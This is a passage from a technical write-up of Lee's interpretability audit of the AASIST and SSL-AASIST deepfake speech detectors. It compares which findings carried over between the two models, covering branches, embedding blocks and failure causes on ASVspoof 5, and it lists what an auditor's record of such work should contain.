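The repair experiment is the most useful part of the audit because it measures how many errors each change removes instead of inferring this from activations. The probe adds less independent evidence than it seems to, because it and the refitted last layer are both linear classifiers on the same 160 numbers and should broadly agree. AASIST's embedding may also store information about the class non-linearly, which refitting with a small non-linear layer would test. Lee did not retrain either full network, so how many of the remaining errors retraining would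 fix is unclear.

SSL-AASIST may also have had an advantage on the new collection, ASVspoof 5, which takes its real speech from the English part of Multilingual LibriSpeech. Tak and colleagues list Multilingual LibriSpeech among the collections used to train XLS-R, so SSL-AASIST's embedding may have remained informative partly because XLS-R had already been trained on such recordings. Lee recommends testing on In-the-Wild, a collection of celebrity recordings without this overlap, and considers this the experiment most likely to overturn the audit's conclusions.

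Finding the new threshold requires labelled recordings from the new source, and the next source may need a different threshold.

### Which findings carried over

Lee asked the same nine questions of both models. Three findings held on both, one held only under some conditions, three reversed from one model to the other, and two questions did not apply to SSL-AASIST. Three of the nine questions concern deliberate attacks. Of these, one gave a finding that held on both models, one gave a finding that held only under some conditions, and one did not apply to SSL-AASIST. The table gives the other six.

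| Question | AASIST | SSL-AASIST | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does confidence predict errors on the original collection? | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Does a single direction change the answer? | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Which branch carries the decision? | Both about equally | Time | Reversed |
| Which parts of the embedding matter most? | Averages and the stack node | Maxima | Reversed |
| Why does the model fail on new recordings? | A less informative embedding | A misplaced threshold | Reversed |
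| Which frequencies carry the evidence? | No single band | No frequency axis | Could not be asked |

"Reversed" somewhat overstates the result on branches, because one model has no clear preference and the other has a strong one. The findings that held also need qualification. SSL-AASIST made only seven errors on the original collection, too few to test reliably whether its confidence predicts them. A single direction changed its answer in the time branch but not in the frequency branch.

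The embedding result is the clearest of the three reversals. The embedding's 160 numbers form five blocks of 32: the maximum and average over the remaining moments, the maximum and average over the remaining frequency bands, and a *stack node* that gathers information from both branches. Because the last layer is linear, an inspector can divide its decision exactly between the blocks. For each number, she multiplies the difference between its averages for real and synthetic clips by the difference between its weights for the two logits. She then adds the 32 products in each block to get that block's contribution.

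In AASIST, the stack node contributed 5.92 of the total gap of 20.46, or 29%. In SSL-AASIST, it contributed 1.27 of 18.60, or about 7%. The contribution of the maxima over time rose from 0.36 in AASIST to 6.42 in SSL-AASIST. Together, the maxima over time and frequency contributed 8% in AASIST and 62% in SSL-AASIST. Lee admits that someone who studied only AASIST would probably have presented the stack node's large share as a property of the design, when it was only a fact about one trained model.

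This calculation uses neither a probe nor a patch, so it avoids the problems of both. But it shows only what the last layer adds up, and the same information may reach several blocks. It also cannot show that the new front end caused the change, because the models differ in their training data and in how they summarise the grid.

Patching individual positions can test specific frequency bands in AASIST but not in SSL-AASIST. AASIST's frequency branch has 23 positions that correspond to known frequency bands. The largest effect from patching a single position was only about 0.038, compared with 0.60 to 0.72 for the whole branch, so no single band determined the decision. In SSL-AASIST, the 42 matching positions are abstract outputs of the speech model. An inspector could instead filter one band out of the original recording and measure how the answer changes, then filter out an equally wide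 band elsewhere as a control. This sonar-style test works on both models because it doesn't depend on what their internal positions represent.

The figure of three findings out of nine can't be used to estimate how often such results carry over, because Lee chose the questions and tested only one pair of models. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that detectors can differ in this way. They examined three detectors, based on the speech model WavLM, that performed similarly on ASVspoof 5 but relied on different cues, such as the gaps between speech, flaws in particular speech sounds and the overall quality of the spectrum. Experiments that masked parts of the input supported this.

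Lee suggests AASIST3 as a third model for the audit. According to norwytch, every public copy is faulty, with an equal error rate of about 63%, and classifies everything as real. Anyone extending the audit should first check that the downloaded model reproduces its published accuracy.

### The record an auditor should keep

Lee kept a log that allowed additions but no deletions, so later changes of mind remain visible. The audit's results suggest what such a record should contain:

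| Item to record | Result that shows why |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis before the first test | Lee expected activations to predict errors better than the model's confidence. On ordinary errors in the original collection, AASIST's confidence scored 0.954 and the best internal measure 0.659. |
| The layer tested, and the reason for choosing it | A probe on AASIST's frequency branch suggested that a cheap repair could remove 48% of errors, but the repair removed 39%. |
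| The size of each intervention, with its unit | Readers can't tell how far Lee's pushes moved the activations. |
| The control's result beside the raw result | A raw effect of 0.895 included 0.645 that a random patch also produced. |
| The result in both directions | In SSL-AASIST's time branch, the probe's direction could turn "real" into "synthetic" but not the reverse. |
| Every test, including invalid and uninformative ones | "Two of six" includes a test in which neither direction worked. |
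| Errors for each class separately | AASIST's confidence scored 0.656 over all new clips but 0.339 among the real ones. |
| The data used to fit each repair and the data used to score it | The 85% reduction in SSL-AASIST's errors counts as evidence because Lee chose the threshold on separate clips. |
| The exact model, collection and number of seeds | The stack node contributed 29% of the decision in AASIST and about 7% in SSL-AASIST. |
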